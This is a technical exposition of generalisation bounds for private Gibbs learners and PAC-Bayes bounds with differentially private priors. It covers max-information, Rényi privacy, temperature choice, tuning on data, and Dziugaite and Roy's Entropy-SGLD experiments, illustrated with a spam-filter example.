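Rogers and colleagues (2016) were the first to extend the max-information bound to approximate privacy. Lampert and colleagues note that this result holds only for certain combinations of the parameters and was meant to show rates, not to give numbers. Their own bound for $\alpha > n\delta$ has explicit constants. With $\alpha_0 = \alpha - n\delta$, it is

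$$k \le \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{8} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\alpha_0)}{2}} + \frac{n\delta}{\alpha_0}\, c,$$

where $c = e^{2\varepsilon} + \varepsilon - 1 + e^{\sqrt{32\ln(1/\alpha_0)/n}}$, or about 1.4 in the email example. If $\delta = 10^{-7}$, the engineer's gap bound stays at 0.032. It rises to 0.033 at $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and to 0.038 at $\delta = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $n\delta$ is 0.1 and no bound at 95% confidence is available this way.

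The theorem of Jung and colleagues still works there because it does not multiply $\delta$ by $n$. In its general form, the announced estimate $a$ differs from the true risk by at most

$$t + (e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + c + 2d$$

except with probability $b/c + \delta/d$, for any positive $c$ and $d$. Suppose the engineer's draw has $\delta = 10^{-5}$, and the engineer publishes the training error with Laplace noise of scale 0.0033. Publishing it raises $\varepsilon$ from 0.0744 to 0.1044. Taking $c = 0.005$ and $d = 0.0004$, the estimate is within about 0.15 of the true risk at 95% confidence. The term due to $\delta$ contributes only 0.0008 of this.

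Some learners have a better description than a single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$. Rényi privacy of order $r > 1$ limits the Rényi divergence between neighbouring outputs,

$$D_r(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{r-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}\right)^{r}\right],$$

to some number $\rho$. Averaging a power of the density ratio tolerates rare large privacy losses but still penalises them. For such learners Lampert and colleagues prove that

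$$k \le v + 2\sqrt{v\ln(2/\alpha)} + \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{r - 1}, \qquad v = \frac{n}{8}\left(\rho + \frac{\ln(8/\alpha)}{r-1}\right)^2.$$

This holds for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. There is no threshold at $n\delta$, because a single Rényi guarantee implies an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee for every positive $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ increases as $\delta$ decreases.

Logistic regression with its ordinary, unbounded loss is an example. In the earlier setting with a standard normal base measure, the theorem of Gopi and colleagues gives a shift of $s = 0.0744$ at $\beta = 372$, so $\rho = 0.0744^2\, r/2$ for every order $r$. The best order is about 47, which bounds the gap in 0–1 error by about 0.08. Converting to $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ first, with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, would give about 0.09. Lampert and colleagues use the Rényi bound for neural networks trained with noisy gradients,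 which are not purely private.

### Which route to use

The table gives the engineer's bounds at 95% confidence for an exact Gibbs draw with $\varepsilon = 0.0744$. The stability bound applies to the gap averaged over draws, while the others apply to the gap for a single draw.

| Route | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Counting the 1,000 classifiers, without privacy | 0.022 |
| Conditional distribution of the sample, sharper constants | 0.031 |
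| Max-information, 2026 | 0.032 |
| Max-information, 2015 | 0.046 |
| First transfer theorem | 0.074 |
| Conditional distribution of the sample, published constants | 0.104 |
| Amplification over many samples | 0.97 |
| Uniform stability with McDiarmid's inequality | above 1 |

For one exact draw with a bounded score, the formula $\varepsilon/4 + \sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$ is the simplest choice and gives the smallest of the privacy bounds. The max-information bound is only slightly larger, and it is better when a later step reuses the data or when the engineer wants to carry over a tail bound other than Hoeffding's.

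If $\delta$ comes only from an imperfect sampler, it is better to add the sampler's total variation error $\theta$ to the failure probability of the bound for an exact draw than to use approximate privacy. With approximate privacy, the max-information argument works only for failure probabilities above $n\delta \approx 2n\theta$. Approximate or Rényi privacy is necessary when the exact Gibbs distribution is not purely private, as with an unbounded loss.

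With only 1,000 classifiers, the engineer does better by ignoring privacy. A union bound over all of them limits the gap to $\sqrt{\ln(1{,}000/0.05)/(2n)} = 0.022$ whichever one the engineer picks, including the one with the fewest training errors. At $\beta = 372$, privacy gives the smaller bound with more than about nine million classifiers.

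## Choosing the inverse temperature

Raising $\beta$ makes the draw fit the sample more closely but raises the bound on the generalisation gap. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 emails, the bound on the true risk is lowest at $\beta = 372$. With so few classifiers, however, the engineer can prove a better guarantee by choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors.

### How closely the draw fits the sample

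Suppose there are $|H|$ hypotheses with a uniform base measure, and let $m$ be the lowest training error among them. On every sample, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the Gibbs draw satisfies

$$L_S(h) \le m + \frac{\ln(|H|/\alpha)}{\beta}.$$

The proof, which Smith also gives in his lecture notes, compares each bad hypothesis with the best one. If $L_S(h) \ge m + t$, the probability of drawing $h$ is

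$$\frac{e^{-\beta L_S(h)}}{\sum_{h'} e^{-\beta L_S(h')}} \le \frac{e^{-\beta(m + t)}}{e^{-\beta m}} = e^{-\beta t},$$

because the sum in the denominator includes the best hypothesis. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the chance of drawing any of them is at most $|H|e^{-\beta t}$. This equals $\alpha$ when $t = \ln(|H|/\alpha)/\beta$. At $\beta = 372$, the engineer's draw makes at most 266 more mistakes on the 10,000 emails than the best classifier does, with 95% confidence.

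Integrating this tail bound gives an average excess of at most $(\ln|H| + 1)/\beta$. A short argument in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) removes the 1. Let $C$ be the sum in the denominator. Then $\ln G_\beta(h) = -\beta L_S(h) - \ln C$. Solving for $L_S(h)$ and averaging over the draw gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim G_\beta}[L_S(h)] = \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(G_\beta) - \ln C}{\beta} \le m + \frac{\ln|H|}{\beta},$$

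where $\mathrm{Ent}(G_\beta)$ is the entropy, the average of $-\ln G_\beta(h)$. The inequality holds because the entropy of a distribution over $|H|$ outcomes is at most $\ln|H|$, and $C$ is at least $e^{-\beta m}$. For the engineer, the average excess is at most 0.0186.

This bound is somewhat loose. At $\beta = 372$, the largest possible average excess is 0.0119, which occurs when one classifier is best and the other 999 each make about 146 more mistakes than it does.

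### Balancing fit against the gap

For a Gibbs draw the average gap is at most $\beta/(2n)$. Adding the two bounds and averaging over samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(h)] \le \min_{h'} L(h') + \frac{\ln|H|}{\beta} + \frac{\beta}{2n}.$$

The true risk of the best classifier can replace the lowest training error here because $m$ is at most the training error of that classifier, which on average equals its true risk. The last two terms therefore bound the excess risk, meaning how much worse the draw is on new data than the best available classifier. Their product does not depend on $\beta$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

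$$\beta = \sqrt{2n\ln|H|} \approx 372, \qquad \text{excess risk} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln|H|}{n}} \approx 0.037.$$

The last column of the table replaces the gap bound with the one from counting classifiers, $\sqrt{\ln|H|/(2n)} \approx 0.0186$, wherever that is smaller.

| $\beta$ | $\varepsilon$ | Fit, $\ln\lvert H\rvert/\beta$ | Gap, $\beta/(2n)$ | Total | Total, counting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
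| 50 | 0.010 | 0.138 | 0.0025 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 186 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.0093 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 372 | 0.074 | 0.0186 | 0.0186 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 744 | 0.149 | 0.0093 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.0014 | 0.25 | 0.251 | 0.020 |

The engineer doesn't need to choose $\beta$ precisely, because a value twice or half the best one raises the total by only a quarter. To halve the total, the engineer would need four times as many emails, with $\beta$ doubled and $\varepsilon$ halved.

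Many analyses use a cruder gap bound of $\varepsilon = 2\beta/n$, which follows from the plain swap argument. The best $\beta$ is then 186, and the total is 0.074. Quadrupling the gap bound only doubles the total because the engineer can compensate by raising the temperature.

The best $\beta$ is higher when the lowest training error is small. Suppose that error averages 1%. The odds form of the gap bound shrinks with the training error, and choosing $\beta$ to balance this bound against the fit gives $\beta \approx 1{,}560$ and an average true risk of at most 2.0%. The engineer has to guess this average before seeing the sample, but a wrong guess only makes the bound larger than necessary.

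### Picking the best-fitting classifier instead

A counting argument bounds the average gap between true risk and training error by 0.0186 for empirical risk minimisation. Because this method always returns the classifier with the fewest training errors, the same bound applies to its average excess risk. The privacy-based bound on excess risk for Gibbs sampling is exactly twice as large. In a single run, at 95% confidence, the true risk exceeds the lowest training error by at most 0.061 for the Gibbs draw and at most 0.022 for empirical risk minimisation.

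Using the exact worst case for the fit would lower the private total from 0.037 to 0.030, which is still larger than 0.0186. The odds form does not change the comparison either. If the best classifier has a training error of 1%, Chernoff's bound over all 1,000 classifiers limits its true risk to 1.6% at 95% confidence, whereas the bound from privacy is 2.0% and holds only on average.

The last column of the table shows why privacy doesn't help. Counting the 1,000 classifiers bounds the generalisation gap at every temperature, so the engineer can raise $\beta$ without limit and the guarantee keeps improving. A finite $\beta$ is useful here only if the output itself has to be private.

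### The generic private learner

In the first use of the exponential mechanism for learning, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that a Gibbs draw has a true risk within $\tau$ of the best in the class, except with probability $\alpha$, if the number of data points is at least about

$$n = 6\,\ln\frac{|H|}{\alpha} \cdot \max\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon\tau},\, \frac{1}{\tau^2}\right\}.$$

With the engineer's $\varepsilon$ and 10,000 emails, $\tau$ is about 0.08 at 95% confidence.

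The proof derives generalisation from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, not from privacy. Together they keep every training error close to the corresponding true risk, which accounts for the $1/\tau^2$ term. The utility bound then ensures that the draw fits nearly as well as the best hypothesis, which accounts for the $1/(\varepsilon\tau)$ term. An ordinary learner also needs about $\ln(|H|/\alpha)/\tau^2$ data points, so privacy multiplies the sample size by at most a constant factor when $\varepsilon \ge \tau$, and by about $\tau/\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

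Nissim and Stemmer pointed out in 2015 that the union bound is unnecessary, because a private learner that reaches a low training error also generalises. The argument therefore no longer needs a finite class.

### Large and infinite classes

With infinitely many hypotheses, $\ln|H|$ is infinite, but the fit depends on something that can stay finite: how much of the base measure lies near the best hypotheses. Let $A_t$ be the set of hypotheses whose training error is within $t$ of the minimum. The Gibbs distribution minimises the expected training error plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)/\beta$ over all distributions $Q$. Comparing it with the base measure restricted to $A_t$, whose relative entropy to $P$ is $\ln(1/P(A_t))$, gives

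$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim G_\beta}[L_S(h)] \le m + t + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{P(A_t)}.$$

For a finite class, taking $t = 0$ recovers $\ln|H|/\beta$. Counting hypotheses gives no bound for an infinite class. But if 1% of the base measure always lies on hypotheses whose training error is within 0.005 of the lowest, then with 10,000 data points the best $\beta$ is about 303 and the excess risk is at most 0.035.

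Xu and Raginsky note that a base measure with more weight on the best hypothesis also reduces the sample size needed. If the engineer guesses well and gives the classifier with the lowest true risk a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001, the excess risk bound falls from 0.037 to 0.021. If the guess is wrong and that classifier has a probability of one in a million, the bound at the same $\beta$ is 0.075.

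*Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) turns this idea into a general theorem. It requires that $1/P(A_t)$, averaged over samples, grow no faster than a power of $1/t$. Losses that change smoothly with the weights satisfy the condition. Suppose there are $d$ weights between 0 and 1 with a uniform base measure, and moving every weight by at most $t$ changes the loss by at most $t$. Then $P(A_t)$ is at least $t^d$ for small $t$. Taking $t = d/\beta$ bounds the loss of fit by

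$$\frac{d}{\beta}\left(1 + \ln\frac{\beta}{d}\right).$$

With 10,000 data points and the best $\beta$ in each case, the bound on the excess risk is 0.11 for 10 weights, 0.29 for 100 and 0.77 for 1,000. The theorem covers logistic regression and neural networks with bounded weights, but only when the number of weights is small compared with $n$. Its published constants are meant to show rates of convergence and are too large for the engineer, because they would give an excess risk bound of 0.43.

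The number of weights need not be small if the predictor is sparse. If a predictor may use only 10 of 1,000 features, a first Gibbs draw can choose the features and a second can choose their weights. There are about $e^{54}$ sets of 10 features, so the loss of fit in the first draw is at most $54/\beta$. The total privacy parameter is the sum of the parameters for the two draws.

The base measure can also put too little mass near good hypotheses for any private learner to succeed. *Learning with Differential Privacy* revisits an example by Chaudhuri and Hsu in which each classifier labels a number $x$ between 0 and 1 as positive if it exceeds a threshold. These classifiers are easy to learn without privacy. Take one tiny interval and more than $e^{\varepsilon n}$ others, none of them overlapping. Give each interval a sample of $n$ points inside it, half on each side of its centre, with only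 those on the right labelled positive. A threshold outside the interval gets half of the points wrong, so a learner with an average training error below 5% must choose a threshold inside it with probability at least 0.9. The samples for any two intervals differ in at most $n$ points. Privacy therefore requires that, on the first interval's sample, the learner choose a threshold in each other interval with probability at least $0.9\,e^{-\varepsilon n}$. These probabilities add up to at least 0.9, but the first interval also needs at least 0.9, and the total cannot exceed 1.

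Rounding avoids the problem. If the thresholds and the data are 64-bit numbers, $\ln|H|$ is 44 and the engineer's excess risk bound is 0.094. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues have a more general result, in which the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible data points.

Privacy simplifies the proof of generalisation but does not make more problems learnable. *Learning with Differential Privacy* proves that non-private algorithms can learn every problem that private ones can, and the threshold example shows that the converse is false.

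### The cost for a statistical estimate

A high temperature reduces accuracy, and the effect is clearest in parameter estimation. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, $\beta = n$ gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Lowering $\beta$, known as tempering, flattens the posterior by a factor of $T = n/\beta$. Foulds and colleagues compare the variance of a single draw with the lowest variance that any regular estimator can achieve in large samples. For a broad family of models, including coin tosses and normal data, the ratio is $1 + T$. The 1 comes from the variation of the posterior mean across datasets, and the $T$ comes from the random draw around that mean. This extends a result in *Privacy for Free*, where the ratio for an ordinary posterior draw is 2.

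For a fixed $\varepsilon$, $T$ does not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Replacing one toss changes the log-likelihood by at most $\ln 4$, so $T = 2\ln 4/\varepsilon$. At the engineer's $\varepsilon$ of 0.0744, $T$ is 37, and a draw based on 10,000 tosses estimates the probability only as precisely as the proportion of heads in about 260 tosses.

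Foulds and colleagues recommend adding Laplace noise to the summary statistics instead. For the coin, adding noise of scale $1/\varepsilon \approx 13$ to the number of heads gives the same privacy. If the true probability is 0.3, the noise raises the variance of the estimate by 17%, and that percentage tends to zero as the sample grows. In their simulation, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a true probability of 0.1, the tempered draw was better only for samples of about 10 tosses or fewer. The bounds for every $\varepsilon$-private learner also cover the noisy estimate, so a Gibbs draw is a poor choice for a model this simple. It is more useful when no short list of statistics summarises the data.

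### The temperature with the lowest true risk

The value $\beta = 372$ minimises an upper bound, and the true risk may be lowest somewhere else. Aminian and colleagues show that the average training error never rises with $\beta$, since its derivative is minus the variance of the training error under the Gibbs distribution. Bu, in *Towards Optimal Inverse Temperature in the Gibbs Algorithm*, derives the counterpart for new data:

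$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim G_\beta}[L_{S'}(h)] = -\mathrm{Cov}_{h \sim G_\beta}\bigl(L_S(h),\, L_{S'}(h)\bigr),$$

where $S'$ is an independent test sample. Lowering the temperature therefore helps as long as the hypotheses that do better in training also tend to do better on new data.

Bu analyses mean estimation with squared loss and a normal base measure. Let $v$ be the variance of the data divided by $n$, and $\sigma_0^2$ the variance of the base measure. If $v < \sigma_0^2/2$, the best $\beta$ is infinite, so the learner should return the sample mean. Otherwise a finite $\beta$ is best. For example, suppose the data have variance 100 and the base measure is centred on the true mean with variance 1. With 100 data points, the best $\beta$ is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 at either $\beta = 0$ or $\beta = \infty$. With more than 200 data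 points, the best $\beta$ is infinite.

In Bu's simulation of linear regression with 100 data points, the true risk fell throughout the range of $\beta$ tested. The generalisation gap jumped to 0.4 and then declined to 0.2 as $\beta$ increased. A bound that grows steadily with $\beta$ cannot reproduce this decline, so minimising the bound can lead to a temperature that is much too high. Bu's formula gives a best temperature, but it depends on the true mean and the noise, which a learner does not know.

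Predictions averaged over the whole distribution are much less sensitive to temperature than predictions from a single draw. Statisticians call $\beta/n$ the learning rate. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) finds that, for moderately large samples, all learning rates in a fixed range bounded away from zero predict almost equally well, so choosing among them by predictive performance is ill-defined. In its numerical example, the choice stops mattering once the learning rate exceeds a threshold that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which corresponds to $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{n}$. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) reports that another selection method, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model, can be exactly uninformative about the learning rate in Gaussian models.

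### Tuning on the same data

If an engineer tries several temperatures and uses the training data to choose the best one, $2\beta/n$ is no longer the privacy parameter. Suppose the rule is to use $\beta = 5{,}000$ if the lowest training error is below 10% and $\beta = 50$ otherwise. Suppose also that the best classifier makes 1,000 mistakes, which is exactly 10%, and all the others make 1,100. Then $\beta$ is 50 and the best classifier has a probability of 0.0016. If replacing one email reduces its mistakes to 999, $\beta$ becomes 5,000 and the probability rises to almost 1, more than 600 times as high. With $\beta$ fixed at 5,000 in advance, the probability could rise by a factor of at most $e^1 \approx 2.7$.

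For a generalisation bound, a fixed grid solves the problem cheaply. Before seeing the data, the engineer lists $k$ values of $\beta$. The engineer then makes one draw at each and applies the single-run bound to every draw with failure probability $\alpha/k$. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, all of the bounds

$$L(h_j) \le L_S(h_j) + \frac{\beta_j}{2n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\alpha)}{2n}}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, k,$$

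hold together, so the engineer can keep whichever draw has the smallest right-hand side. Ten values instead of one raise the last term from 0.012 to 0.016. If each value is double the one before, say from 20 to 10,240, some value lies within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the best $\beta$, which raises the sum of the fit and gap bounds by at most 6%. The classifier selected this way is not private in general, since the final choice uses the training errors directly.

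If the output has to be private, the final choice must also be private, and its privacy parameter adds to those of the draws. Four draws at $\beta = 93$, 186, 372 and 744, followed by a Gibbs choice among them at $\beta = 372$, have a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.35. The bound on the average gap is then 0.088.

*Learning with Differential Privacy* avoids this addition by splitting the data. The learner runs on separate parts, and an exponential mechanism picks among the results according to their errors on a part that no run has used. The scheme is meant to raise confidence, but it could equally well be used with a different temperature for each run. Each email affects only one run or the final choice, so the overall $\varepsilon$ is the largest of the separate ones. But each run has less data. With five parts of 2,000 emails each, keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.0744 requires $\beta = 74$, and the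 bound on the loss of fit rises from 0.019 to 0.093.

An engineer who does not need privacy can set aside 2,000 emails and test ten candidates on them. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, each true risk exceeds the corresponding test error by at most 0.036 at 95% confidence, whatever the temperatures. The grid lets the engineer train on all 10,000 emails, but its bound is 0.035 at $\beta = 372$ and larger at any higher $\beta$. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) lists a method that also tunes on held-out data, picking the learning rate with the smallest error on held-out class labels.

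## Using a private sample as the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound

In the bounds so far, the private draw is the classifier the engineer deploys, so the high temperature that keeps the bound small also makes the classifier fit worse. A PAC-Bayes bound lets the engineer use the private draw only to pick out a promising region of hypotheses, then fit the sample within that region by any method, private or not. Dziugaite and Roy used this idea in 2018 to compute bounds for neural networks, but their bounds depend on an unproved assumption about the sampler. Lampert and colleagues removed the assumption in 2026 and obtained valid but much larger bounds.

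### The bound and its prior

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a randomised predictor, which draws a fresh hypothesis from a distribution $Q$ for each prediction. Let $L_S(Q)$ and $L(Q)$ be its training error and true risk, averaged over draws from $Q$. The bound measures the distance between them by the relative entropy between two biased coins:

$$\mathrm{kl}(u \,\|\, v) = (1-u)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-u}{1-v}\right) + u\,\ln\!\left(\frac{u}{v}\right).$$

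Fix a prior $P$ without looking at the data. In the version that Andreas Maurer proved in 2004, for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ every distribution $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(L_S(Q) \,\|\, L(Q)\bigr) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\alpha)}{n}.$$

Since this holds for every $Q$ at once, the engineer can choose $Q$, called the posterior, after seeing the sample. The bound is the largest true risk that satisfies the inequality. With a uniform prior over the 1,000 spam filters and $Q$ concentrated on a single filter, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. If that filter has a training error of 10% on the 10,000 emails, its true risk is at most 11.7% at 95% confidence.

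Neural networks are harder. The usual choice for $P$ and $Q$ is a pair of normal distributions over the weights. If both have standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and their centres are $w_0$ and $w_1$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \frac{\|w_1 - w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a network with 1.2 million weights and 60,000 training images, moving each weight by $0.1\sigma$ during training gives a relative entropy of 6,000, and a posterior with no training errors then has a true risk of at most about 9.5%. Moving each weight by a full $\sigma$ gives a relative entropy of 600,000 and a bound of 99.995%. A prior centred on random weights is usually too far from any good network. A larger $\sigma$ helps only if the network still works when its weights vary that much.

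*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best achievable value of most PAC-Bayes bounds depends only on how the training error is distributed under the prior. A small value requires enough prior probability on good predictors, and a prior with a lower average error can give a worse bound. In the paper's example with 500 data points, a prior split evenly between a perfect classifier and one that is wrong half the time gives a bound of 6.2%, while a prior entirely on a classifier with 10% training error gives 15.5%.

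### A private draw as the centre

The prior in the theorem may depend on the unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$ but not on the sample. Dziugaite and Roy reason that a prior on which no single data point has much influence must mostly reflect $\mathcal{D}$. They therefore draw weights $w_0$ from a Gibbs distribution on the training sample and use a normal distribution centred on $w_0$ as the prior, with a covariance fixed in advance. Anything computed from a private output alone has the same privacy guarantee, so the prior is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if the draw of $w_0$ is.

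For an $\varepsilon$-private choice of prior $P_S$, their theorem states that with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(L_S(Q) \,\|\, L(Q)\bigr) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_S) + \ln(4\sqrt{n}/\alpha)}{n} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The last two terms are the penalty for using the sample twice. They come from the max-information argument that gave a bound for a single run, applied here to the choice of prior.

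1. For each fixed prior $P$, call a sample bad if Maurer's bound with failure probability $\alpha'$ fails on it for some $Q$. An independent sample is bad with probability at most $\alpha'$.
2. Let $k$ be the max-information of the private draw with slack $\alpha/2$. The real sample is then bad for the prior that it produced with probability at most $e^{k}\alpha' + \alpha/2$.
3. Choose $\alpha' = e^{-k}\alpha/2$, so that the total is $\alpha$. The term $\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\alpha')$ in Maurer's bound becomes $\ln(4\sqrt{n}/\alpha) + k$.

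The penalty is therefore $k/n$, and inserting the 2015 bound on $k$ gives the formula. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) generalises the argument to convert any PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed prior into one with a data-dependent prior of small max-information. *Efficient hyperparameter optimization by way of PAC-Bayes bound minimization* (2020) extends the method to approximate privacy, and *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) applies it to networks that learn representations of their inputs.

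The proof does not require $Q$ to be private. For example, the final classifier can be drawn from a Gibbs distribution whose base measure is centred on $w_0$. This second draw is not $\varepsilon$-private, because it uses the sample again, but the bound still applies. The temperature of the second draw can be as low as desired, as long as $Q$ stays close enough to the prior.

This freedom loosens the bound only slightly for the engineer with 1,000 classifiers. If $P_S$ and $Q$ both put all their probability on the one classifier drawn at $\beta = 372$, the relative entropy is zero. With the 2026 bound on max-information and a training error of 10%, the gap is then at most 0.023, compared with 0.020 from Chernoff's bound for a single draw.

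### The size of the penalty

A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the penalty but leaves $w_0$ closer to a random guess, which increases the relative entropy. Dziugaite and Roy find that the best $\varepsilon$ is often much less than 1. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the penalty shrinks as $1/n$, as fast as the factor in front of the relative entropy. Their MNIST experiments follow this rule, with $\varepsilon \approx 0.0327$ for $n = 60{,}000$.

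The penalty at that setting has fallen twice since the first version of the theorem. That version used an older transfer theorem, which turns a failure probability $b$ for a fixed prior into $3\sqrt{b}$ for a private one. The square root doubles the logarithm in the bound, which is why the constant is large. The table gives the penalties at 95% confidence, and its last column gives the bound on the true risk when the training error is 2% and $Q$ equals the prior.

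| Version | Penalty | Value | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2\max\{\ln(3/\alpha),\, n\varepsilon^2\}/n$ | 0.0021 | 3.1% |
| Published | $\varepsilon^2/2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(4/\alpha)/(2n)}$ | 0.0007 | 2.7% |
| With the 2026 constants | $\varepsilon^2/8 + \varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$ | 0.0003 | 2.5% |

A prior fixed in advance has no penalty, and the corresponding bound would be 2.3%, but such a prior would be very unlikely to have a training error of 2% already. With the 2026 constants, the private prior is worth using whenever it lowers the relative entropy by more than about 20 nats. This is a small reduction for networks with a million weights, where the relative entropy can reach thousands of nats.

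### The Entropy-SGLD experiments

Dziugaite and Roy came to private priors through Entropy-SGD, the training method that chooses weights $w$ by maximising the local entropy $F(w; S)$. They noticed that the method was already optimising a PAC-Bayes bound. Take as prior a normal distribution centred on $w$ with variance $1/(\tau\gamma)$ in each direction, where $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are the parameters of the local entropy. Then

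$$\min_Q \bigl\{\tau L_S(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)\bigr\} = -\ln \mathbb{E}_{w' \sim P}\bigl[e^{-\tau L_S(w')}\bigr] = -F(w; S) + \text{constant}.$$

The left-hand side is the part of a linear PAC-Bayes bound that depends on $Q$, and its minimiser is the Gibbs distribution with base measure $P$. Maximising $F$ therefore gives the prior with the smallest bound, but this prior depends on the sample, which invalidates the bound. The failure was visible in practice, as Entropy-SGD could reach almost zero training error on random labels with the very small noise its designers used.

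Dziugaite and Roy fixed this by adding noise to the updates of $w$, so that in the long run $w$ follows a Gibbs distribution with local entropy as its score. They called the result Entropy-SGLD, after the Langevin sampler it uses. The final predictor is the Gibbs posterior around $w$, which they also sampled with Langevin steps.

Their main test was a two-class version of MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. They trained a convolutional network with about 127,000 weights and two fully connected networks with about 0.8 million and 2.4 million. In a second set of runs, they replaced the labels with coin flips, so every classifier had a true risk of 50%.

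With true labels, the convolutional network had a test error of about 2%, almost the same as its training error, and the bound was roughly 3%. With random labels, it did not overfit even after thousands of passes through the data. The two fully connected networks performed nearly identically although one had almost three times as many weights, as expected if $\varepsilon$ rather than the number of weights limits overfitting. Sampling the convolutional network's weights directly according to training loss at the same $\varepsilon$ gave an error about 3 percentage points higher.

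Dziugaite and Roy put the test error on MNIST at 5 to 10 times that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and suggest that differential privacy may be too strict for this purpose. On the usual ten-class task, the test error was 3–8% and the bounds were about 3 percentage points higher. One fully connected network did overfit random labels on this task, by about 2 percentage points, after roughly 1,000 passes.

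In the companion paper's experiment on 50,000 MNIST images, Dziugaite and Roy ran a Langevin sampler at an inverse temperature of 1,000 to find the centre of the prior, then drew the posterior at a higher inverse temperature.

| Inverse temperature of the posterior | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The bound gets worse as the classifier gets better, and at least part of the reason is computational. The relative entropy of a Gibbs posterior contains the logarithm of the average of $e^{-\tau L_S}$ over the prior. The estimate of this average uses 100,000 networks drawn from the prior. Only networks with very low loss contribute much to the average, and random draws almost never include one, so the estimated relative entropy is far too large.

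### If the sampler has not converged

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that $w$ is an exact draw from a private Gibbs distribution, which Dziugaite and Roy could not check. They ran the sampler far beyond the point where it seemed to settle, and they describe the resulting bounds as optimistic. They saw almost no test errors above the bounds. Repeated violations would have revealed a bad approximation, but test errors can stay below a loose bound even if the approximation is bad.

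One of their CIFAR-10 test errors exceeds the bound when the bound is recalculated with the 2026 constants. With $\varepsilon = 0.32$ and $n = 50{,}000$, they report a training error of about 6%, a test error of about 19% and a bound of about 32%. The first version of the penalty, $2\varepsilon^2 = 0.205$, accounts for nearly all of that bound, so their estimate of the relative entropy must have been small. The 2026 constants reduce the bound to about 11%, well below the measured test error. A correct 95% bound should rarely fail by so much. Most likely, the sampler was still far from its target, although the estimate of the relative entropy, which also relied on a Langevin sampler, may have been too low.

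Dziugaite and Roy do have a theorem for imperfect samplers. Let $w$ be the sampler's output and $w^*$ an exact private draw, and suppose we can pair the two so that they are usually close. The prior centred on $w^*$ is private, so the bound holds for it. The engineer doesn't know $w^*$ and calculates the relative entropy $K$ to the prior centred on $w$. If both priors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and $D = \|w - w^*\|/\sigma$, then

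$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(Q \,\|\, P_{w^*}\bigr) \le K + D\sqrt{2K} + \frac{D^2}{2}.$$

To prove this, write out the log-ratio of the two normal densities, which is linear in the weights. Its average under $Q$ depends on the distance from $w$ to the mean of $Q$, and that distance is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. (The published proof uses the average distance from $w$ to a draw from $Q$ and bounds it by a formula that is correct only for a network with one weight. Using the mean of $Q$ repairs the argument.)

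The sampler's output does not have to be private. The program that encodes the data set in the later digits of an exact Gibbs draw is not private, but its $D$ is tiny, so the PAC-Bayes bound hardly changes.

A small 2-Wasserstein distance $W$ between the distributions of $w$ and $w^*$ is enough to control $D$. There is a pairing of $w$ and $w^*$ in which the average of $\|w - w^*\|^2$ is $W^2$, so by Markov's inequality $\|w - w^*\|$ is at most $10W$ except with probability at most 0.01. The engineer adds this 0.01 to the failure probability.

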